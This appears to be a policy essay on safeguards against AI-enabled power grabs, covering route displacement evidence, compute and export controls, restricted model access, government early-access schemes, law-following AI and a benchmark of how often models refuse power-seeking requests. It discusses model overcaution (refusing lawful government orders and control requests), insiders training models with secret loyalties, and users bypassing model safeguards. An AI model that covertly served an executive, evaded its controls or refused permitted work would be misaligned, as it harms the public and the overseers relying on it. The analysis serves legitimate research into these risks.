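American airports began screening all passengers and their hand luggage in early 1973. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, the economist William Landes used the pattern of earlier years to estimate that, without the searches, there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred. Screening was therefore very effective against hijackings, but the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of crime.

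*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested whether new government policies led terrorists to switch to other kinds of attack. It used quarterly counts of each kind of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988, and a statistical model in which the number of attacks of one kind could depend on recent numbers of every kind. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, all increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations.

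For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates methods of preventing crime, the review combined five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings in each period and nearly seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on hijackings and other attacks was not statistically significant.

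Taken at face value, this is close to complete switching. It is the strongest evidence from any field that a single-route safeguard only redirects people, but it is weaker than it looks for three reasons. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely describe the same events. A result that is not significant also doesn't rule out a real reduction that was too small or too irregular to detect. And the total counts a hijacked airliner and an assassination as one attack each, although they may do very different amounts of harm.

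Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete records for the 828 before 1986. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. When the researchers separated hijackers by motive, they found that these policies had reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

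This conflicts with Enders and Sandler's finding that international terrorists did hijack fewer planes. The two papers use different data and methods, which may explain the disagreement. Both findings suggest that terrorists kept attacking, whether by hijacking planes or by other means. Many hijackers who were not terrorists wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom. They had far fewer alternatives, since kidnapping a diplomat, for example, would not have got them to Cuba.

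Blocking an attack can also prevent copycat attempts. Dugan and colleagues describe research by Robert Holden on American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for extortion led to two, while failed hijackings led to none. An early failure might similarly discourage people elsewhere from trying to seize power, and a count of people who switch routes would leave out this benefit.

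Governments can also act against terrorists directly instead of guarding their targets. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which capture or kill terrorists or destroy their resources. Offensive measures should be harder to get around, because a group needs people and money for every kind of attack. Yet Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which led to two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. A measure aimed at every method at once can still fail, and that includes shared safeguards on AI.

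### Election fraud in Ghana

Election-rigging is a closer match for AI-enabled power grabs, because the people who do it are organised, want power and can choose among several methods. In 2008 Ghana's Electoral Commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. Some of the surplus came from people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake. But parties also had good reason to inflate the register, since extra votes look suspicious unless the register has extra names to match. Party workers drove supporters to registration centres, and the state hardly ever prosecuted false registration.

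In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups to test the effect of election observers. They chose 13 constituencies at random to receive observers and 26 comparable ones to receive none. Constituencies are divided into small districts called electoral areas, and within the 13 they sent observers to about a quarter of these, chosen at random. They could then compare areas with an observer, areas near an observer, and areas in constituencies without any.

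A simple comparison showed no effect from the observers, but Ichino and Schündeln found one when they took each area's neighbours into account. Within the 13 constituencies, the register grew by 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in areas without one. But each observer within five kilometres added 2.7 points to an area's growth, as one would expect if party workers drove their supporters to a nearby centre. Fraud that had moved to nearby areas made the unobserved areas worse and hid part of the pattern.

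The observers also seem to have discouraged fraud more widely. Registration grew by about 4 points less throughout constituencies with observers, perhaps because party workers heard that observers were around but didn't know where they would appear. So although some fraud moved to neighbouring areas, registration in an unobserved area with one observed neighbour still grew by 1.4 points less than in an area in a constituency without observers.

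Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without the observers. They call the displaced portion substantial but don't put a figure on it. By a rough calculation from their results, using the average number of voters and observed neighbours in each area, deterrence alone would have removed about 26,000 registrations, so roughly four-fifths of the registrations that observers deterred reappeared elsewhere.

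The margin of error on this figure is wide. If observers had no constituency-wide effect, chance would still produce an estimate this large about one time in 12. Still, the remaining fifth could matter in a close election. Ichino and Schündeln calculate that the same programme across Ghana would have prevented 87,000 registrations, in a year when the opposition won the presidency by fewer than 50,000 votes. They warn, however, that their constituencies were not representative and that effects might change at that scale.

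In a second experiment, at polling stations during Ghana's 2012 elections, observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched, according to *Electoral fraud or violence*. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* reports that even in districts with many observers, relocation raised overvoting by only 13 per cent, so observers still reduced fraud overall. Where the parties competed closely, fraud fell even at stations with no observer. In party strongholds, however, it moved to unobserved stations on a large scale, because the dominant party had a local network that could organise the move. In competitive areas, party activists moved violence rather than fraud, since violence takes less organisation.

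### When governments change their methods

The Ghanaian party workers mostly did the same thing in a different place, but governments under scrutiny can also switch to different methods, which are sometimes worse. In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno examined 144 countries between 1990 and 2007. They argued that a government that expects competent monitors on polling day may rig the contest earlier, by pressuring courts, officials and the press. On average, high-quality monitoring was associated with a weaker rule of law, poorer administration and less media freedom. This link is harder to interpret than the results of Ghana's experiments because monitors don't choose countries at random, though Simpser and Donno used statistical methods intended to account for this.

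Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad similarly found in *Repression Substitution* (2019) that some governments turn to other abuses after United Nations bodies condemn them for a particular one. A government that stops holding political prisoners because of international scrutiny may still want to silence the same opponents.

These studies are directly relevant to safeguards against a head of government. For example, if a legislature forbids using AI to count votes, the president can still use it against journalists for months before the election.

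In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo finds that open ways of ending a democracy have become less common since the Cold War, while subtler ones have become more common. The open methods include military coups with no promise of a return to elections, "executive coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, and blatant fraud on polling day. The subtler methods include coups whose leaders promise early elections, elected leaders weakening the checks on their power one at a time, and governments tilting elections long before anyone votes.

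Bermeo regards the newer methods as rational responses to incentives at home and abroad, which suggests that people switched to them when the older methods were blocked. This is plausible for elected leaders, who can pursue the same aim from the same office by either route. A president who might once have sent troops to close the legislature can now expect to lose foreign aid for doing so, and can get much of the same result by packing the courts.

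The explanation fits soldiers less well. A few have turned from coups to elections, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, but most of the leaders who have dismantled democracies from within were never officers waiting to seize power. Many more countries also began to hold competitive elections after the Cold War, so more elected leaders were in a position to abuse their office. Step-by-step takeovers would probably have become more common even if nobody had switched methods.

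The trend therefore probably reflects both redirection among people already in office and a separate growth in opportunities for everyone else. Soldiers still seize power openly, as they have since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, so ambitious officers have probably not all switched to subtler methods.

### What predicts switching

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement depends on how much offenders want what crime gives them, how familiar they are with other ways to get it, and how close the other opportunities are. Evidence from terrorism and politics broadly supports this, and indicates that organisation also matters.

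Whether people stop or adapt when blocked depends on their motivation. After police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had not been committed to the trade and had done it because it was an easy way to make money. Career criminals and people supporting an addiction are more likely to find another way. The terrorist hijackers in Dugan and colleagues' data resemble this second group, since their rate of attempts showed no statistically significant change after new security measures. These findings fit the earlier suggestion that many people would seize power only if an easy chance arose, but they also imply that the most determined would keep trying.

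People switch more easily between similar methods. Enders says in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. When one kind of attack takes more of those resources, they "will substitute into other similar types of attacks". A group that has weapons, safe houses and people willing to hold hostages can use them in a building as well as on an aircraft. Thieves also prefer methods they know. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that tighter security reduced crime at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles, with no sign of a rise in bank robberies, which take more nerve and different skills.

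Similarly, in Ghana, the effect of an observer on registrations was strongest at the nearest centres and weakened with distance, because travelling further took more petrol and time. For someone trying to take power, a new route is nearer in this sense when more of their existing plan, staff and authority would still be useful on it.

Organisation reduces that distance. Election observers in Ghana mainly moved fraud in party strongholds, though they deterred it elsewhere. An organisation can also get round a barrier by recruiting somebody already on the other side. CREST describes how port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after new security measures were introduced at the port. Staff of port companies and government agencies helped smugglers past checks or supplied them with information and access cards.

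The effect of a block also depends on what it acts on. Metal detectors protect aircraft but not embassies. When Cuba made hijacking a crime, it affected everyone who hijacked a plane in order to land there safely, whichever airline or airport they started from. Dugan and colleagues found that fewer hijackers tried to divert planes to Cuba afterwards. This is the closest example in the literature to a successful block on an enabler, but the people it worked on all wanted to reach Cuba, whereas a terrorist seeking publicity didn't need to land there.

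### Would a president or a chief executive switch?

Most of these predictors suggest that people seeking to concentrate power would switch more often than burglars, because they have more at stake and already run large organisations. The closest comparison is Ghana's political parties, which had vehicles, local networks and a strong wish to win. They apparently relocated about four-fifths of the registrations that observers deterred. A head of state or the chief executive of a leading AI company has more money and better advice than a local party branch.

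However, the people who switched in these studies rarely needed a new role to do so. The party worker drove to another registration centre, and the burglar tried the front door. Bermeo's elected leaders changed their methods while staying in office. Switching routes to AI-enabled power can be much harder, because a chief executive who turns to the military route still can't command troops.

How often plotters are likely to switch therefore depends on which route is blocked and which one they would turn to. Changing AI suppliers takes little work, like driving to the next registration centre, so it would be prudent to assume that nearly every determined president would do it. Moving from one abuse of executive power to another takes more work but no new authority, and the evidence from monitored elections and condemned governments suggests that many would do that too. A chief executive could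 also stay at the company and switch from tampering with models to buying political influence. Switching is least likely where the new route requires an office that the plotter doesn't hold.

Even there, a plotter might cope as the Rotterdam smugglers did when they recruited port staff. A chief executive could recruit a general, for example. But a general who joins a coup risks far more than a port employee who passes on an access card for cash. Recruitment at that level should therefore be slower and more likely to fail, at least while plotters need other people's cooperation.

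Another weakness of the analogy is that nearly all the studies concern acts that people repeat many times. A burglar who finds a locked gate loses little, and a party worker in Ghana who met an observer had little to fear from the courts, but a failed coup can end in prison or death. The evidence is therefore more relevant to plotters who notice a safeguard in advance and choose another plan than to those who run into it halfway through.

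AI could also weaken the restraints that keep ordinary offenders from switching. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists limited knowledge, unfamiliar methods and lack of time among the reasons displacement often doesn't happen. Someone with thousands of capable AI workers would face none of these obstacles, so rates of switching among burglars are better treated as a minimum than as a forecast. However, an AI system can't give an executive a general's legal authority, even if it can explain what that authority includes.

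Guerette and Bowers could average over hundreds of checks, and Ichino and Schündeln over 868 electoral areas. But perhaps a few dozen people in the world will be in a position to attempt an AI-enabled power grab in a given year, and most may never consider it. The average share of blocked people who switch is a poor guide to what such a small group will do. If three people would try and one of them is a fanatic, whether anyone switches depends on which of the three the safeguard stops.

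No study supports a precise figure for the share of people seeking to concentrate power who would switch routes if blocked. As a working assumption, close to 100 per cent seems right for switching suppliers, and about 80 per cent for switching methods within the same office, in line with the rough estimate from Ghana. Half or less is plausible where the new route requires somebody else's position, since only 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for an alternative, even though they usually have one close at hand. In the earlier example of four routes and one plotter, closing the best route is worth almost three times as much if the share is 80 per cent as it is if everyone switches. The estimate of half or less is the least certain, because it depends on generals, engineers and officials continuing to refuse when someone with another kind of power asks for their help.

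## Whether compute and model access can be guarded for every route

A plotter who switches routes will usually still need compute and capable AI models, so a safeguard on either could keep working after the switch, but only if it denies that plotter access. An outsider, such as a criminal gang or a foreign army, must get chips or models from somebody who may refuse. An insider, such as the chief executive of an AI company, already has them. A head of government is closer to an insider, being able to buy what the state doesn't own and pressure anyone who won't sell. Most existing controls on compute and models aim to stop outsiders, but insiders are the people best placed to use the four routes.

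### Why compute looks easy to control

A stolen AI model could fit on a few hard drives, but the chips that train and run the best models fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can count them. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Given the market shares that Stead and Hobbs report for NVIDIA and TSMC, a government could trace most new AI chips to their first buyer by dealing with those two firms alone.

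Governments could make data-centre operators report every large training run and who ordered it. An inspector might then ask why a company spent three weeks training a model that appears in none of its product plans. Governments could also cap how much compute one company may own, or limit how companies use it, for example by requiring extra signatures for any project that takes up more than a tenth of a company's chips.

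Reporting would miss some dangerous uses because they need little compute. Adding a secret loyalty to a finished model might take only the light retraining that technical staff do routinely. A threshold low enough to catch it would also require reports on many harmless projects.

Another option is to spread data centres among countries, but this protects countries from one another much better than it protects citizens from their own government. Longview Philanthropy wants allied democracies to share the compute behind advanced AI, so that no single country holds it all, and to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. If four allied democracies each had 20 per cent of the world's compute, a leader who seized power in one of them would face three others with three times as much in total. But that 20 per cent might be more than enough to replace the civil service and run an army of robots at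 home.

### How well chip export controls have worked

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the results are the best available evidence on whether anyone can control compute. Smugglers have got some chips through. In December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

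Chips get harder to control after the first sale because they pass through computer manufacturers, data-centre owners and cloud companies, any of which may resell them or rent them out. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the buyers were on US blacklists.

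Inspections can expose a suspicious buyer, but sometimes only after the chips have arrived. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, in June 2025, but this had no effect on the chips Megaspeed already owned. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had given NVIDIA the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

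Having few suppliers also means relying on companies that profit from the sales they are supposed to refuse. In November 2026, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the Justice Department to examine whether NVIDIA had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

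US lawmakers worry that Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. Customs inspections would not catch this, but the owner of the computers could still cut the customer off, which nobody can do once a smuggled chip is running in China.

Efficiency gains also weaken compute limits. Suppose a buyer can get only an eighth of the chips needed to train a dangerous model, and better methods halve the number needed every year. After three years the buyer has enough. The same methods help whoever has the most chips, so the largest owner may stay just as far ahead. A compute limit is therefore better at preserving one actor's lead over another than at keeping a capability out of reach permanently.

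The Trump administration has also changed the rules by deciding to let NVIDIA export its H200 chips to China, a decision discussed on a Lawfare podcast in December 2025. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. Chinese buyers have meanwhile turned to other suppliers. Mills reports that Chinese manufacturers had 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while NVIDIA's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent.

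None of these figures measures how much computing power the controls kept out of China. Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught, and a market share doesn't measure the size or quality of the total supply. The scale of the shipments was still unknown in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The controls have made advanced chips harder to buy, but a well-funded outsider can still get some.

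### Why export controls say little about insiders

Export controls are meant to keep chips from unauthorized owners, so they would not stop a chief executive from misusing chips that an AI company legally owns or rents. NVIDIA has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. It would show that the AI company's chips were all in the correct building, but not whether they were training a customer-service model or a model secretly loyal to the executive.

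To restrain that executive, someone outside the company would need to see what its chips were doing and have the power to stop them. Export controls have not tested a rule like this. It could be easier to enforce than an export ban, because inspectors would know where the data centres were and have jurisdiction over them. It could also be harder, because the company would know far more than the inspectors about what each project was for.

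Export controls do not bind the president either, since the Commerce Department enforces them and answers to the president. Congress can still demand an explanation. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily. But a hearing takes place months after the decisions it examines, and a president about to seize power may act before one is held.

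### Restricting a model or sharing it

A developer can restrict a dangerous model to very few people, which helps keep it from criminals and terrorists. But if someone who already has the model wants to concentrate power, the restriction increases their advantage over everyone else. Sharing the model among several parties reduces that advantage.

Anthropic did some of each with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. According to Anthropic's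 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and the company then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

This kind of sharing would help against someone planning to hack an army's robots. Suppose the restricted model can find 50 flaws in the robots' software and public models can find ten. If only the developer has the restricted model, a gang can't use it to find the flaws, but the developer's chief executive could learn of 40 that nobody else knows about. If the robots' manufacturer also has the model, it can repair all 50, which protects the robots from the chief executive too.

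Project Glasswing gave its partners the model for defensive security work. It wasn't designed to help a legislature, court or newspaper keep up with a president or an AI company. Anthropic also decided who took part, although it suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term.

The restriction on outsiders was imperfect too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model soon after its release, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. If a contractor's access could be enough to defeat the restriction, the restriction was unlikely to stop senior staff.

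By December 2026 the public had access to much of the AI capability that vetted organisations had. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, except that Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. The safeguards are unlikely to block a task such as planning a political campaign, so a journalist with Fable should be about as well equipped for it as a bank with Mythos.

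Anthropic's staff can still use the next model before the journalist or anyone else outside the company. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of records on how customers use Mythos, so that it can check for misuse. To watch for a power grab from inside the company, someone independent of its executives would need similar records of what those executives and their staff do with unreleased models.

### Early access for the government

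The United States has gone some way towards giving officials the same models as company staff, but mainly officials in the executive branch. The executive order that Forethought cited, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give "the Federal Government" access to the most capable models up to 30 days early and help choose the partners who get them next. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also says that its provisions on frontier models don't authorise compulsory licensing.

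Another part of the order could spread access more widely. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order doesn't mention Congress or the courts, though. "The Federal Government" could in principle include them, but every body the order names to design the framework belongs to the executive branch.

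The framework has some protections against misuse by individual officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with restrictions on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so company staff would still have had access to each model before officials did. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders could not check who would read the logs.

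The power to decide when everyone else gets access to a model matters more than a 30-day head start. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, by the Atlantic Council, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was reacting to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The public waited 19 days for Fable to return. During the last five of those days, the government let approved organisations use Mythos, the more powerful model.

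OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, O'Brien reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The company said it did so at the government's request and did not want the practice to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing who could use the newest AI without a law, a process or oversight.

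Critics on both the American left and right think this amounts to licensing. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, and that later demands may concern what the AI is allowed to say. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. The Center also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

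These events show that the executive branch can cut off public access to a frontier model within hours and then restore it for a few selected users. They aren't evidence of an attempted power grab. But a control that the president's appointees operate can't be relied on to restrain the president, and it could help a president who wanted opponents to have weaker AI.

The Atlantic Council's proposals would divide that power. The government would have to publish its criteria and, within 48 hours, send committees in both houses of Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and companies could appeal. The executive could still respond to a real emergency, but would find it much harder to turn one into a lasting advantage. However, the proposals would not give Congress access to the models, which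 a committee might need to judge whether the evidence was sound.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch Fable off because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model, because it has published the numbers that make the model work and anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer usually has no record of what they do with it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months.

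Any restriction can keep a capability from outsiders only for a limited time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. The US framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials were separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models. Such restrictions could keep a model out of government offices but could hardly remove copies that people had already downloaded.

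The same open models also offer some protection against a power grab. A president can't cut off a newspaper's access to a model that runs on the newspaper's own computers, and a chief executive can't secretly make that copy less helpful. As long as open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, an insider who can use the closed ones has a fairly small lead. Huang told senators that open models also help researchers examine AI and make it safer, although his company sells the chips that many of these models run on.

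A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI begins to improve faster. If open models stayed six months behind while progress became five times as fast, the gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. An executive might also stop releasing new models, and competitors who could no longer study or copy them might fall further behind.

Open-weight models are therefore a useful check on exclusive access today, but during very rapid progress they would be a poor substitute for giving trusted institutions the best models. The earlier objection to publishing models that can design weapons also applies to open-weight models.

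### Who could enforce a control on each route

Economic dominance requires both compute and model access, and insider control requires model access. Restricting either one helps only if somebody can withhold it from the likely actor. The table gives a judgement for each route.

| Route | Likely actor | Would a compute control bind? | Would an access control bind? | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
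| Insider control of models | Chief executive or senior staff | Only if it covers use inside the company | Yes, if it applies to executives | The board, outside auditors and a regulator |
| Executive misuse | Head of government | Rarely | Rarely, if there are several suppliers | The legislature and courts |
| Military automation | General or head of government | Rarely | Mainly against hacking | The legislature and several military commands |
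| Economic dominance | Leading company | Yes, if it caps ownership | Yes, if the company must share its best models | The government, including competition authorities |

An AI company's board could immediately require the chief executive to get other people's approval before using an unrestricted model, but executives may have influence over their boards. A regulator would be more independent of the company, but a president could use it to gain access to the company's models. If logs of each use went to the regulator, auditors and a congressional committee, none of them alone could easily hide what the logs showed.

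A head of government can rent compute, buy ordinary models from competing firms and download open ones. An agency under the president can't be expected to deny the president access. The National Security Agency already wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026), so withholding them from the executive branch looks unrealistic. But Congress controls spending, and Forethought suggests strengthening the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, so that it can examine AI used for national security. This would help Congress limit what the government does with AI.

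On the military route, restricting new purchases would not disarm robots the army already owns. A limit on how many robots one person can command would do more, but Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs US autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it. Congress could put such a limit into one of the annual defence or intelligence bills it has to pass anyway.

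Controls on compute and model access would limit economic dominance more directly than any other route to power. A government could cap a company's chip purchases or require it to share its models, but it would have to do so while it could still enforce its decisions. If the company's data centres were in another country, that country's government would have to cooperate too.

The earlier example of one plotter and four routes shows how much a control's effect depends on who it binds. Before any safeguard, the total risk was 10 per cent. Suppose a cap on compute halves the chance of success through economic dominance, from 10 to 5 per cent. The total risk doesn't change, because the plotter was going to tamper with AI models instead. Now suppose the company requires approval for using its best models in training, which cuts the chance of successful tampering from 50 to 30 per cent. The plotter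 turns to buying political influence, which has a 45 per cent chance of success, and the total risk falls to 9 per cent. If the approval rule also covers using the models for political strategy, and cuts that chance to 27 per cent, the plotter goes back to tampering and the total risk falls to 6 per cent. A company that wants its access rules to guard more than one route should therefore apply them to everything its executives ask the best models to do, including work unrelated to training AI.

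## Whether AI refusal holds when the user can change supplier

AI refusal could restrain a head of government better than controls on compute and model access could. If AI systems refused illegal orders, they could restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials used to provide.

Refusal by machines would work differently, however, because copies of one model are likely to respond alike. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is about half a per cent. If 50 copies of one model held those jobs instead and the model complied, probably no copy would object. If the model refused, the president couldn't get round it by finding a more willing copy, but could replace all 50 at once by changing supplier.

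### Proposals for AI that refuses

Some developers already ask their models to refuse this kind of help. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic states in its constitution that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI states in its Model Spec that its models should not help erode civic participation. A plan to strike an opponent's supporters off the electoral roll would conflict with both commitments. A chief executive who secretly takes control of a company from its board may be concentrating power illegitimately without directly affecting how citizens take part in politics.

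The word "illegitimately" matters because people often seek power in acceptable ways. A model that refused to help anyone gain power would be useless to a candidate for mayor or the founder of a small business. But the word leaves a lot to the model's judgement, such as whether a method is fair and whether anyone could later reverse the result.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed law-following AI, which uses the law as its standard instead. As Forethought summarises the idea, developers would train AI systems in government to follow the law and not just their instructions. One attraction is that a legislature makes the law in public and courts settle disputes about it, so a supplier doesn't have to impose its own values on an elected government.

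Forethought says the proposal leaves open which laws the AI should follow, in which settings the law should require such AI, and how sure a system must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. The choice of laws matters because an AI ambulance dispatcher that refused to break a speed limit would be dangerous.

That last choice could decide whether officials tolerate the system. Suppose a department gives its AI 10,000 orders a month, ten of them illegal. A model that refuses nine of the illegal orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones would block about 100 lawful orders a month along with the nine illegal ones. Officials would then have a legitimate reason to ask for a less cautious model, and a plotter could make the same request without attracting suspicion.

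In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency had a good reason for its requests, and the fix was sensible, but the episode shows that a model's refusal may not be final when the customer is a government and the supplier wants to help.

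Forethought also suggests a narrower rule, that government AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. This should produce fewer mistaken refusals because few ordinary tasks resemble steps in a coup, though recognising the tasks that do is still hard.

### Orders that are hard to judge

Some orders look lawful out of context. A general might tell an AI system to move 200 armed robots to a depot near the legislature for an exercise. A human officer might have heard rumours, watched the news or asked a colleague why the exercise was in the capital. A model on a classified network may have only the general's explanation, and the general could invent one, such as a terrorist threat. The plainly illegal order may come only once the robots are in position.

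In other cases, lawyers disagree about what is legal. An agency might buy commercial location records and ask AI to compile a file on every adult in the country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US government that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A law-following model might refuse to build files that a court would later allow, or build files that a court would forbid only after officials had used them.

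The hardest cases are orders that are legal but still concentrate power. A president with a majority in the legislature might enlarge the supreme court, replace the heads of independent agencies and change the election rules. An AI that follows the law would help with each step and then enforce the new rules, because they would be law. A model trained to avoid illegitimate concentrations of power might refuse, but then the private company that trained it would be overruling elected representatives on what counts as legitimate.

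Law-following AI is most useful against a sudden seizure of power, because that nearly always involves a serious crime. It offers much less protection against the gradual methods that elected leaders have increasingly used since the Cold War. A broader clause on legitimacy could cover some of those methods, but governments would have more reason to object.

### How often models refuse to help people gain power

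Martorell and colleagues tested how readily current models help with requests that would shift power. Their benchmark, PowerBench, has 576 of these requests, divided equally among three types. In the first, the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone. In the second, the user wants someone else to lose power but wouldn't gain any. In the third, the user wants to take power from someone else. Another 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, would shift nobody's power, but a model might refuse them for other reasons.

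In one request, a scholar who has just finished a doctorate asks how to get a job at the foundation that runs the country's largest open research archive. The foundation plans to have a single official set the archive's terms alone, replacing a vote of all its contributors, and the scholar wants to be that official. As in the other power-shifting requests, the user doesn't mention any illegal or harmful method.

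The researchers sent each request once to each of 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. An automated judge counted an answer as a refusal only if it gave the user no significant help towards the goal. On 60 transcripts that people had also labelled, the judge matched the majority label 88 per cent of the time.

| Request | Average refusal |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
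| Reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else (all cases) | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone, and least often when nobody would lose any. The average for taking power was 6 percentage points higher than the other two power-shifting averages added together. Something about taking power, beyond one person's gain and another's loss, therefore seems to make models refuse more. Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models resist the entrenchment of power.

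The rise in refusals from 13.8 to 41.3 per cent is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes AI will refuse to help with a coup. Refusals of the control requests showed no similar rise, so the models weren't just reacting to the mention of large groups. The models also refused requests set in government more often than average, although they showed a similar tendency on the controls.

However, much of the difference between models comes from general caution. Models that refused many requests to take power also tended to refuse many control requests. A model could therefore score well by refusing everything, and its government customers would probably ask the developer to change that.

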